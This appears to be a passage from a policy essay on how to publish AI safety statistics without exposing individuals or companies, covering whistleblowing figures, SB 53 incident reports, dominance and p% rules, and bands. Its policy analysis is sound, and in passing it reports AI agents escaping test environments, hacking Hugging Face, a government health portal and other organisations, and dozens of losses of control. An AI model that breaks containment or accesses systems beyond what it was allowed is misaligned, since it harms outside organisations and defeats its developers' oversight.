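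The index has only three annual data points, and several of the series have no data for 2023. Most of the usage figures describe consumers, although the study is mainly about businesses and AI agents. The index also can't show how losses are distributed, but an insurer needs to know whether a thousand incidents cost $10 each or one of them cost $10 million.

None of these problems comes from a privacy threshold. Developers could make the totals more useful by separating bans by type of misuse, stating how many they reversed on appeal and noting when they introduced a new detection method. Anthropic had a security reason to withhold descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, and developers have a similar reason to be vague about how they catch people, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of successful appeals.

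### Conversations that developers leave out

Some researchers object that company statistics have limited use because the companies choose what to include. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, as saying that "there is no independent source to corroborate" company reports. Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines seven existing datasets of conversations that users agreed to share. It covers 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025.

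The Observatory can show outsiders kinds of use that a company report omits and lets them compare models from different developers. It is too small to check the rates of rare harms. If 0.15% of its users showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be seven or eight people spread across dozens of models. Anthropic's pilot had about ten times as many conversations in each of its three samples, but nobody using Anthropic Insights for research, including Anthropic's staff, sees the original conversations.

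*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found no mention of erotic or pornographic conversations in recent reports from two AI companies, even though journalists and researchers have widely documented such conversations. A minimum of 100 users would not hide a topic this common. The companies may have removed these conversations on purpose or included them in a broad category such as content creation.

For safety statistics, this kind of filtering could matter more than any minimum cohort size, because it can remove a group that is large enough to meet the minimum if its subject is sensitive. For example, a report that leaves out sexual conversations can't show how often a chatbot has them with children, even if there are thousands of cases.

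Independent researchers filter by topic too. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with 478,498 English-language conversations from WildChat and removed those labelled as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, along with those that ChatGPT had refused immediately. It then analysed 100,000 of the rest. These exclusions may be reasonable for a study of everyday failures, but they mean the results can't show how often people succeed in misusing a model. The study states its exclusions, so readers can take them into account.

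Classification can unintentionally hide information. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared measures based on chat logs with a nationally representative survey of workers and found that the chat-based measures tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that span many occupations. A safety report could have the same problem if its classifier labelled both a wrong drug dose and a misspelled name as "inaccurate information".

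A developer could help readers tell these causes apart by publishing separate counts of the conversations it excluded because they came from business customers, filtered out by topic, withheld for security, or removed because they fell below the privacy threshold. In a study of 250,000 conversations, these totals would reveal almost nothing about any individual user.

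## Figures on employees' safety concerns

A developer with hundreds of millions of users may have only a few thousand employees, and perhaps a dozen of them know enough about a particular safety test to complain about it. They also know one another, so the person most likely to try to identify a complainant from the figures is a manager or colleague who remembers who was present.

### What colleagues can work out

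Managers often hear about a complaint long before anyone publishes a figure. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a misconduct investigator interviews the people involved, discusses the findings with departments such as HR, and then reports to the appropriate manager. Suppose an investigator interviews a manager in May about a skipped test. If the developer later publishes that its only safety concern that month came from a contractor, the manager can rule out every permanent employee on the team, while an outsider would learn almost nothing.

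Staff surveys have a related weakness, because each participant already knows one of the answers. Suppose five members of a team rate the statement "I could raise a safety concern without suffering for it" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the developer publishes an average of 2.0. The five answers must add up to 10. If four of the members share their answers of 3, 2, 2 and 2, which add up to 9, they can work out that the fifth answered 1.

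A manager can narrow down the team's individual answers without anyone's help. If the manager is sure that one contented team member answered 4, the other four answers must add up to 6, so at least two of those people chose 1 and none chose more than 3.

Rounding to one decimal place gives no protection here, since 10 is the only total that produces an average of 2.0 from five answers. With 25 answers, the total could be 49, 50 or 51. Rounding to a whole number would help the small team, because an average of "2" could then mean any total from 8 to 12, and the four colleagues could tell only that the fifth person chose 1, 2 or 3. But the published average would also stay at 2 if four of the five people each lowered their answer by a point, taking the total from 12 to 8.

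Five is a common minimum for showing managers their team's survey results, and some employers use ten. In a team of five, four people could work out the fifth person's answers by comparing their own with the team's results. Nine people in a team of ten are much less likely to do this. But with a minimum of ten, a team of eight gets no result of its own. Its answers go into the department's average, which can hide problems in one badly run team.

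Developers also survey small groups of their own staff for evidence about their models. If a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, reports that none of 16 employees surveyed thought the model could replace a junior researcher, anyone who knows who took part can tell how each of them answered. If one of the 16 disagreed, colleagues may try to guess who it was, and an employee who expects this has a reason to agree with the majority. It is also difficult to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites earlier METR research on this difficulty in similar surveys.

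METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a finding based on an interview with one employee. METR wanted to check Anthropic's written answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on Slack, but METR had managed to interview only one person by the time it published. It reported no substantial inconsistencies between that person's account and the company's. Any colleague who knew about the interview could tell what the employee had said, though this probably did no harm because the two accounts agreed. If they had conflicted, METR would have had to choose between exposing its source and leaving out its most important finding.

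### What developers disclose

A developer can publish its rules for raising a concern without exposing anyone, but publishing how many people used them and what happened next is riskier. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), treats these as two levels of transparency. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its whistleblowing policy. To reach Level 2, it must also publish evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation, the share of reports made anonymously, and the share of reporters who later left the company.

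No major AI developer had reached Level 2 in AIWI's assessments. The table gives each company's most recent position, as described by AIWI or the company.

| Developer | Whistleblowing policy | Figures on use and outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public since October 2024, expanded in January 2026 | No commitment to publish |
| Anthropic | Partly public since December 2025, updated in March 2026 | One statement to METR, no regular figures |
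| Google DeepMind | Not published as of January 2026 | None |
| Meta | Not published as of January 2026 | None |
| xAI | Not published as of January 2026 | None |
| Mistral | Not published, or only in fragments, as of December 2025 | None |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reached a similar result in late 2025. It gave all eight developers it assessed, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, a score of zero for measuring the effectiveness of their whistleblowing systems. Meta and Alphabet did not respond when Transformer asked them, for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, whether they would publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI received a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign from an AI company it would not name.

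OpenAI's current policy, dated 12 January 2026, gives staff an anonymous reporting channel called the Integrity Line and treats AI safety concerns as a separate category. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive policy from any frontier developer. But AIWI found no mention in the policy of performance indicators or of regular reports on whistleblowing to the board, employees or the public. California law requires quarterly reports to officers and directors, and AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may produce these without mentioning them in the policy.

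Even if OpenAI published its counts, they would be difficult to interpret. The policy encourages staff to raise safety concerns through normal business channels, such as product launch discussions, so the Integrity Line would receive only some of them. Many safety concerns also would not fit the categories "upheld" and "rejected". OpenAI investigates misconduct to determine whether someone broke a law or company policy, but when it reviews a safety concern, it checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.

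A retaliation rate would have a similar gap. Under its policy, OpenAI may contact employees 30 to 45 days after it closes an investigation into matters such as harassment or retaliation, to ask whether they have suffered for reporting. The policy doesn't describe a similar follow-up after a review of a safety concern. The Future of Life Institute's standard is at least 12 months of active monitoring, since an employer can wait until the next round of promotions to punish someone.

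Anthropic's public policy is narrower, covering only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published. AIWI still credited it as the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own reporting system. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

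The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires the company to document each report of potential noncompliance and its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, whether or not Anthropic substantiated them. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly notify the board and may also notify the public. Anthropic therefore has the records it would need to publish a yearly total, but the policy does not commit it to doing so.

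A developer would still have to decide what to count. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for employees' safety concerns: an emergency alert system, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected RSP violations. A total for the anonymous channel would leave out everything in the other two. An employee who asks informally whether a shortened test breaks the rules, and hears that it does not, may never file a report. A developer could count those questions separately, but some employees ask informally because they don't want to appear in a record.

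### The only figure so far is zero

Anthropic has disclosed one fact about the use of its channel, which is that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks or the measures against them. It said this during the 2025 review, when METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the sabotage risk report or the documents the report relied on.

Publishing a count of zero doesn't expose anyone, but it can make later figures more revealing. If Anthropic gives the figure when it is zero and declines to answer when it isn't, every manager on the relevant teams can infer from a refusal that somebody has complained. To avoid this, a developer that suppresses small counts has to publish "fewer than five" for any count from zero to four, though readers then can't distinguish a year with no reports from a year with four.

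That loss may be smaller than it seems, since a zero, like any low count, may only mean that staff did not report their concerns. METR had a related worry about incidents in general, and recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting them so that statements about finding none would be more convincing. For employee concerns, a staff survey could measure how many people had seen something they thought worth reporting and how many of those had reported it.

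### The case for publishing counts

AIWI argues that companies that take whistleblowing seriously should already measure how well their whistleblowing systems work, so publishing the results is only a matter of transparency. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. It also cites International Chamber of Commerce guidelines that encourage companies to publish such figures.

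A developer with 60 internal concerns isn't necessarily in worse shape than one with six, though companies may fear that a high count will make them look unsafe. AIWI cites some evidence for this from a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines. Reporting may not have caused the difference, since a well-run company might both encourage complaints and give regulators less reason to fine it.

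The case for publishing retaliation rates is stronger, because no outsider can calculate them. AIWI cites research by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Internal reporters would be expected to make up most of these cases even if internal reporting were fairly safe, because most whistleblowers report internally first. About three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisation, according to the programme's 2021 report. To judge the risk, an employee needs to know what share of internal reporters suffered retaliation, and only the employer knows how many internal reporters there were.

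### The case against publishing small counts

The retaliation rate is also the figure most likely to expose someone. Suppose four people raised safety concerns last year and one of them has since left. If the developer publishes that 25% of reporters left the company, and only one person left the safety teams that year, colleagues will conclude that this person had probably filed a report. A future employer who hears about it might conclude the same.

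AIWI's argument that companies lose nothing by being transparent is about publishing policies, which contain no information about individual reporters. Figures on employees' concerns could reveal who raised them. In the EU, OpenAI's policy bars it from disclosing, beyond authorised staff, "information from which their identity may be directly or indirectly deduced" unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires it. Publishing a table that let a colleague deduce who had complained would breach that policy. AIWI notes that the consent requirement appears only in the policy's EU appendix, so employees in San Francisco can't tell whether they have the same protection.

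The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets. A yearly count of employees' concerns seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret, though documents an employee takes to a journalist might.

A developer can reduce the risk without withholding everything. It could publish one company-wide total each year, and wait to publish a retaliation rate until, for example, 20 employees had reported concerns over several years. At four a year, that would take five years, by which time the managers responsible might have left. A quicker option is to have an outside reviewer examine every case and publish a judgment, with no breakdown, on whether the company protected the employees who reported concerns. Anthropic already plans to commission a third-party review roughly once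 a year of whether it follows the RSP's main procedures, and it could extend that review to retaliation. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, but employees who reported concerns would not risk being identified from a published rate.

### Whether anonymity makes staff more candid

Minimum cohort sizes are meant to protect people who speak up and encourage others to do so. Evidence from AI companies shows that many employees are afraid to speak up, but not how much a promise of anonymity would change that.

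AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at frontier developers and found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. One person who answered its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. If so, even a team's training figures could be sensitive. These accounts help identify employees' fears, but they are weaker evidence of how common those fears are because they come from people who chose to talk to a whistleblowing charity.

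AIWI designed a survey of AI insiders with these fears in mind. Every question is optional, so respondents don't have to name their employer. The survey doesn't record IP addresses, and AIWI stores any contact details separately from the answers. Leaving out the employer removes one of the most useful clues for an intruder, but companies can't be compared unless enough respondents name their employer.

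*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

Movchan Agency published its survey on its own blog, under a headline that is stronger than the question supports. The question covered "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns, so an engineer who said nothing about an exaggerated product demonstration would count towards the 82%. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of frontier developers, so the result is not a rate for OpenAI or Anthropic. Someone who stays silent in a meeting may also file an anonymous report afterwards. The reasons people gave are more useful than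 the headline figure. Both concern money and careers, and an employee who expects to lose unvested shares has good reason to care whether a team-level figure could identify them.

None of this evidence compares staff who were promised anonymity with staff who weren't, or a minimum reporting group of five with a minimum of 20. A developer could make the second comparison fairly easily by telling a random half of its employees that managers would see results only for groups of at least five, telling the other half that the minimum was 20, and honouring both promises. If 40% of the first half reported pressure to skip tests, the developer would need about 390 answers from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% in the second. Several AI developers have enough employees to do this.

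Employees may care less about the minimum cohort size than about who can read their individual answers, which a minimum for published figures doesn't control. OpenAI addresses this concern for its Integrity Line by telling employees that it has no access to metadata that could identify an anonymous reporter. A staff survey would need a similar assurance before anyone could expect its minimum cohort size to affect how people answered.

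### Britain's yearly whistleblowing reports

Britain puts the duty to publish on regulators instead of employers. Since 2017, most of the bodies the government has designated to receive whistleblowers' reports have had to publish yearly figures. Each body reports how many disclosures it received from workers and on how many it decided to take further action. It also summarises what it did and how the disclosures affected its work. It does not have to include details that would identify a worker or an employer, but there is no fixed minimum count for publication.

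A regulator can publish honestly more easily if it protects the employer's identity as well as the worker's, because it doesn't have to accuse a company before it has finished investigating. But it then has to count companies as well as people when deciding whether a group is large enough to publish. That is easy for a financial regulator that oversees thousands of firms but would be much harder for one that oversaw four AI developers. California's attorney general could face the same difficulty with the annual report on AI whistleblowing that state law requires.

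## Incident reports pooled from a handful of developers

From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires two state offices to turn confidential reports about AI developers into yearly figures. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must report on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must report on disclosures by employees. Both reports must contain "anonymized and aggregated information". Each set of figures will cover only a few companies, and each company will know its own share.

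### What SB 53 protects

Neither office may include information that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, or information that another law prohibits. The attorney general must also protect the confidentiality of the employees who made the reports.

SB 53 sets no minimum cohort size, and neither office appears to have announced one by early December 2026. On its reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES offers developers and the public a confidential way to submit reports but doesn't explain how it will combine them.

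The exclusions are no substitute for a threshold. Cal OES could publish a count of one, with the month and type of incident, as long as this revealed no trade secret and endangered nobody. The exclusions don't cover damage to a company's reputation, so a developer that readers could recognise would have to argue that the word "anonymized" protects companies. SB 53 doesn't define the word, which could equally refer to the people harmed or to the employee who filled in the form.

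Outsiders may only ever see the yearly reports, because SB 53 exempts the individual reports from California's public records law. The offices must send their yearly reports to the Legislature and the governor, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly require publication. The state's register entry for the Cal OES report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a space for a link, so the public will probably be able to read the report.

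*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that California's early choices, including how it triages incident information, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years to come. The report treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. If Cal OES withheld every small count, its annual report would add little to that evidence.

### Very few incidents to count

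SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

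Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that only the deception clause applies before any harm has occurred.

SB 53 also covers few companies. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known examples as of 26 January 2026.

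In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The first yearly count of incidents reported under SB 53 could therefore be zero.

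If there are incidents, Cal OES will find it hard to break them down by category. Its form must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A table by quarter, type and internal use would have 32 cells. With three incidents in a year, at least 29 would be empty, and under a threshold of five, Cal OES would have to withhold the others and the yearly total.

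The number of companies reporting incidents may grow. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), released by the governor's office in November, proposes wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies. It cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). More companies would make it easier to meet a threshold, but one of them might still report most of the incidents.

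The attorney general's figures will come from an even narrower group, the "covered employees" whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this could mean a substantial share of a developer's staff or only part of its safety team, and notes that it excludes contractors. Officers and directors see internal disclosures every quarter, so if an engineer also took a case to the attorney general, one of them could recognise it from a single line in the yearly report. Publishing only a total, with no breakdown by subject, would be safer.

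### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York adopted almost the same wording. From January 2028, a state office must publish annual "anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents", according to the text on the New York State Senate website. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what else the annual publication must contain, including other information relevant to model safety and any recommended changes to the law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

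The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives developers the same 72 hours. Its first yearly report is due in January 2029, according to the software vendor Carahsoft.

| Jurisdiction | Time to report an incident | First yearly report on incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2027 |
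| New York | 72 hours | January 2028 |
| Illinois | 72 hours | January 2029 |
| European Union | Depends on severity | No equivalent |

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but it doesn't require a comparable yearly count. Its definition of a serious incident is broader than California's, because a single death or serious harm to one person's health can qualify. Like California's, it mostly applies only once harm has occurred.

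A developer may have to report the same incident to all three states. If California publishes a count as "fewer than five" and New York publishes the same count as "two", California's threshold protects nobody. The states would have to agree on a minimum, or the lowest threshold would in effect apply in all three.

Illinois also requires independent audits. A developer must publish a redacted copy of its audit report, which explains any failure to comply, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If the published copy showed that the developer had reported an incident late, readers would know that at least one incident in the pooled total came from that developer.

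### When five contributors are too few

Suppose five developers, A to E, report 70, 22, 4, 3 and 1 incidents, and a state publishes the total of 100. The total meets a minimum of five contributors. But B can subtract its own 22 and learn that A reported at most 78 incidents, which is within 12% of the true number.

| Who is estimating A's count | Own incidents | Most that A could have had | Excess over the true 70 |
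| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider | 0 | 100 | 43% |
| C | 4 | 96 | 37% |
| B | 22 | 78 | 11% |
| B and C together | 26 | 74 | 6% |

B can set a tighter upper limit on A's count if it knows that each of the five developers reported at least one incident. C, D and E must then account for at least three of the 78, so A reported at most 75.

Developers are also likely to know something about one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through an industry body. This information can help a member guess a rival's incident count even if no counts are shared.

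The dominance rules that statistical agencies apply to business surveys limit the share of a total that may come from its largest one or two contributors. The example passes a 75% limit on the largest contributor, because A has 70%, but fails an 85% limit on the largest two, because A and B together have 92%. A limit on the largest contributor alone can miss a problem. With counts of 50, 49 and 1, the largest contributor has only half of the total, but the second largest can subtract its own count from the total and learn that the largest has at most 51.

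The p% rule measures this danger directly. Let T be the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the next largest. The total is unsafe if

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left-hand side is what remains after removing the two largest contributors. It is also the error in B's estimate of A, because B can subtract its own incidents from the total but can't tell which of the rest belong to A. In the example, 100 − 70 − 22 leaves 8. If p is 15, the remainder must be at least 15% of 70, or 10.5, so the total fails. If p is 10, it passes.

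No other single developer can estimate A's count more closely than B can. B's count is safer than A's, because A can work out only that B had at most 30 incidents, which is 36% more than the true 22. The rule also implicitly requires at least three contributors. With only two, nothing remains after subtracting both their counts, so the total always fails.

Waiting a year and publishing a two-year total would not help if A still had about 70% of the incidents. Three more incidents from the small developers would raise the remainder to 11, just enough to pass. Rounding the total to the nearest ten would also help. If the published total were 100, the true total could be as high as 104, so B could conclude only that A had at most 82.

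The state would have to keep its value of p secret, as statistical agencies usually do. Suppose the small developers report three more incidents, and the state publishes the new total of 103. B subtracts its own 22 and gets 81. If B knows that the state uses a p of 15, it knows that the other three developers' incidents come to at least 15% of A's. B can then divide 81 by 1.15 to get 70.4 and conclude that A had at most 70 incidents, which is exactly how many A had.

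Neither rule works well for very rare events. If three developers each report one critical incident, the remainder is one, or 100% of the largest contribution, so the total passes easily. But agencies designed these rules to hide the size of a firm's sales when everyone already knows it has some. For critical safety incidents, the sensitive information is often whether a developer had any at all.

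### Matching a count to the news

Readers already know about many incidents. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) covers the months after the attack on Hugging Face. It includes hacks of outside organisations by models from Google, Meta and Anthropic, and an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal of health statistics.

Suppose a state with a broader law than SB 53 publishes a count of one for "unauthorised access to another company's servers, July 2026". Most readers would think of OpenAI even though the state left out the company's name. The count would reveal nothing new about the attack, but readers would learn about OpenAI from any details published with it, such as whether the company reported on time or whether the model had deceived its developer. The state could still publish the count, as long as it treated every such detail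 as a statement about a named company.

Readers could make the opposite mistake in January 2027. If Cal OES reports a single critical incident, many will assume it was the attack on Hugging Face, although the state has said that attack did not qualify. Better-informed readers will conclude that a different, undisclosed and possibly more serious incident occurred, and they will have only a few companies to suspect. Cal OES could prevent the mistake by stating which well-known incidents its count excludes, but this would make it easier to infer that an undisclosed incident occurred.

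Counting only developers can also expose a contractor. The Google and Meta hacks both happened during cybersecurity tests run by the startup Irregular. A spokesperson for Irregular said the Meta case involved a test-environment issue that Anthropic had already disclosed. A category called "failure of an outside tester's environment" could contain reports from three developers and still identify one small company. The state would need to count testers as well as developers before deciding that the category was large enough to publish.

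If a lawsuit discloses one developer's incident count, readers can subtract it from a pooled total to estimate the count for the other developers. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that company officials had told the attorney general's office about more than 80 losses of control over its agents during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. If a later law covered such events and a state published a total of 100 for the same period, readers could infer that the other developers had fewer than 20 between them. That estimate would be less reliable if the definitions or dates differed, but some readers would still make it.

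### Bands for national-security requests

US technology companies have published figures on secret government demands for customer data for more than a decade. They can name themselves but cannot give exact numbers. Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, a company chooses among several formats that report the numbers in bands, with narrower bands for less detailed reports. It can use bands of 1,000 to publish separate figures for different kinds of demand, or bands of 250 if it combines all of them into one number. Bands of 100 are available only for a combined yearly number that is at least a year old.

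The lowest band always starts at zero, so a company that received no demands reports the same "0 to 99" as one that received 80. This avoids a problem with Anthropic's count of zero employee reports, where a later refusal to give a number could reveal that there had been some. When the government first makes one of these demands about a new kind of product, a company using the more detailed formats has to leave some demands out for 540 days. Otherwise, reporting the demand could warn a target that the product was no longer out of the government's reach. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact numbers, and a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2023.

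Bands could work for common AI incidents. A state could report that A had 50 to 74 losses of control in testing and that the other four developers had 0 to 24 each. Readers would see which company had the most, though they couldn't distinguish B's 22 from E's 1. But bands protect A less than the pooled total does. Everyone would learn that A had at most 74 incidents, whereas with the total, B could work out only that A had at most 78, by subtracting its own 22. Bands therefore make sense only after a state has decided that naming developers is acceptable.

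Bands would be much less useful for the most serious incidents, because "0 to 4", like "fewer than five", doesn't show whether any occurred. The US government accepts that uncertainty because it wants to keep surveillance targets from learning what it can monitor, whereas a state that reports dangerous AI incidents is trying to inform the public.

### The former antitrust guideline

US antitrust agencies once had a rule for pooled data that combined a minimum cohort size with a dominance limit. Under their 1996 health care guidelines, they would not ordinarily challenge hospitals and other providers for taking part in a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran the survey and the data were more than three months old. Each published statistic also had to draw on at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25% of it, and readers had to be unable to identify any provider's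 prices or wages.

The five AI developers would fail the 25% limit because A accounts for 70% of the incidents. The other four would need at least 210 incidents between them for A's 70 to be no more than a quarter of the total. The 25% limit is much stricter than the p% rule. If no developer has more than 25%, the two largest contributors have at most half of the total, so the rest together contribute at least twice as much as the largest. With a p of 15, the p% rule requires them to contribute only 15% as much as the largest.

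The Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. The department considered them outdated and too permissive about sharing information. One of its officials, Doha Mekki, argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms had made older data more valuable to competitors, and that an exchange could still be harmful even if it went through an intermediary.

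This criticism was about competition, and it doesn't show that a group of five, with no member above 25%, had exposed anyone's identity. But it is a reason not to copy these thresholds as if they were a tested privacy standard. Developers that pool data privately can also no longer rely on the guidelines. The Frontier Model Forum designed its exchange with antitrust law in mind. A state office that collects reports under a statute is in a different position, since developers don't exchange the data among themselves.

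### Naming the developers

Many readers need to know which company had an incident. A hospital can't use an industry total to choose between two models, and an insurer can't use it to price a particular developer's risk. Pooling is also unfair to careful developers. In the example, E had one of the 100 incidents, but the total gives readers no reason to trust E more than A.

OpenAI's response to the lawsuit perhaps unintentionally supports naming every developer. A spokesperson objected that California was singling the company out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. To judge that objection, readers would need figures for all the developers, using the same definition, and some measure of how much testing each one did. Without that measure, a developer that ran more tests or looked harder for failures would appear less safe.

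Developers have sometimes been slow to disclose incidents. Google disclosed its model's hacks after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, according to ABC News. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the intrusion into the health portal. In both cases the public still learned the company's name, but later than it could have.

The objection is that companies will report less if reporting leads to bad publicity and lawsuits. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing loses value quickly when participants fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum's members include some of the companies a state would name, so they have an interest in this argument, but it is plausible. It is mainly about voluntary sharing, which the Forum distinguishes from reports that the law requires.

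A legal duty to report weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Under SB 53, a large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, and employees can tell the authorities about the failure. However, $1 million is a small sum for a company of that size, and the penalty doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers. Companies also make the initial decision about whether an event qualifies, and the threat of publicity gives them a reason to read the definition narrowly.

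Experts disagree about whether reporting leads to lawsuits. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Thierer warns that incident reports could lead to litigation. Jeanmarie, of the non-profit Future Society, argues that a well-designed system lowers the risk, because a company that learned from reported incidents can show a court that it acted reasonably. Neither offers evidence of how companies behave. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 a month after the Hugging Face attack. At least one developer therefore does not oppose all further regulation, but this does not show that it would agree to the publication of yearly figures under its own name.

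A reasonable compromise would be for a state to name the developer when an incident has caused serious harm, and to pool near misses and voluntary reports, much as aviation keeps a confidential channel for them. Serious incidents are hard to hide and developers are already legally required to report them, so naming the developer would do less to discourage reporting. Near misses are easier to conceal, so the state depends more on the developer's willingness to describe them. The state should still apply the p% rule before publishing any pooled total.

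Employee disclosures require more caution. If the attorney general reported one disclosure from a named developer with 15 covered employees, its managers would know the source was one of those 15, and a subject such as "falsified test results" might narrow the group to two or three. SB 53 allows the office to leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. In the early years, the office may have to withhold all figures for individual companies.

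## How health care, education and aviation publish confidential reports

Neither California office has announced a minimum cohort size for its first report, but public bodies in other fields have used minimums for decades. The table shows the rules that four of them use. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the main US public health insurance programmes, and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) compiles records of births and deaths. The US Department of Education publishes school test results, and Britain's Higher Education Statistics Agency (HESA) publishes figures on university students and staff.

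| Body | What it counts | What it withholds | Further protection | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMS | Patients, admissions, services | Counts from 1 to 10 | No figure that would let readers work out a withheld count | To avoid identifying patients |
| NCHS | Births and deaths | Counts from 0 to 9 | Hides some totals and percentages | Confidentiality promised under federal law |
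| Department of Education | Pupils who took a test | Results for groups of 1 to 5 | Ranges instead of exact percentages for groups of up to 300 | Pupils' privacy |
| HESA | Students and staff | Percentages based on fewer than 22.5 people | Rounds every count to the nearest five | To avoid disclosing personal information |

### Protection beyond the minimum

The CMS rule binds researchers who use CMS patient records. ResDAC, a centre that helps those researchers, gives an example in its *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) in which six of the 2,690 patients who had a procedure were 85 or over. A researcher can merge the two oldest groups into one of 100 patients, hide a second group as well as the oldest (complementary suppression), or publish "<11" for the oldest group and ">1895" for the youngest.

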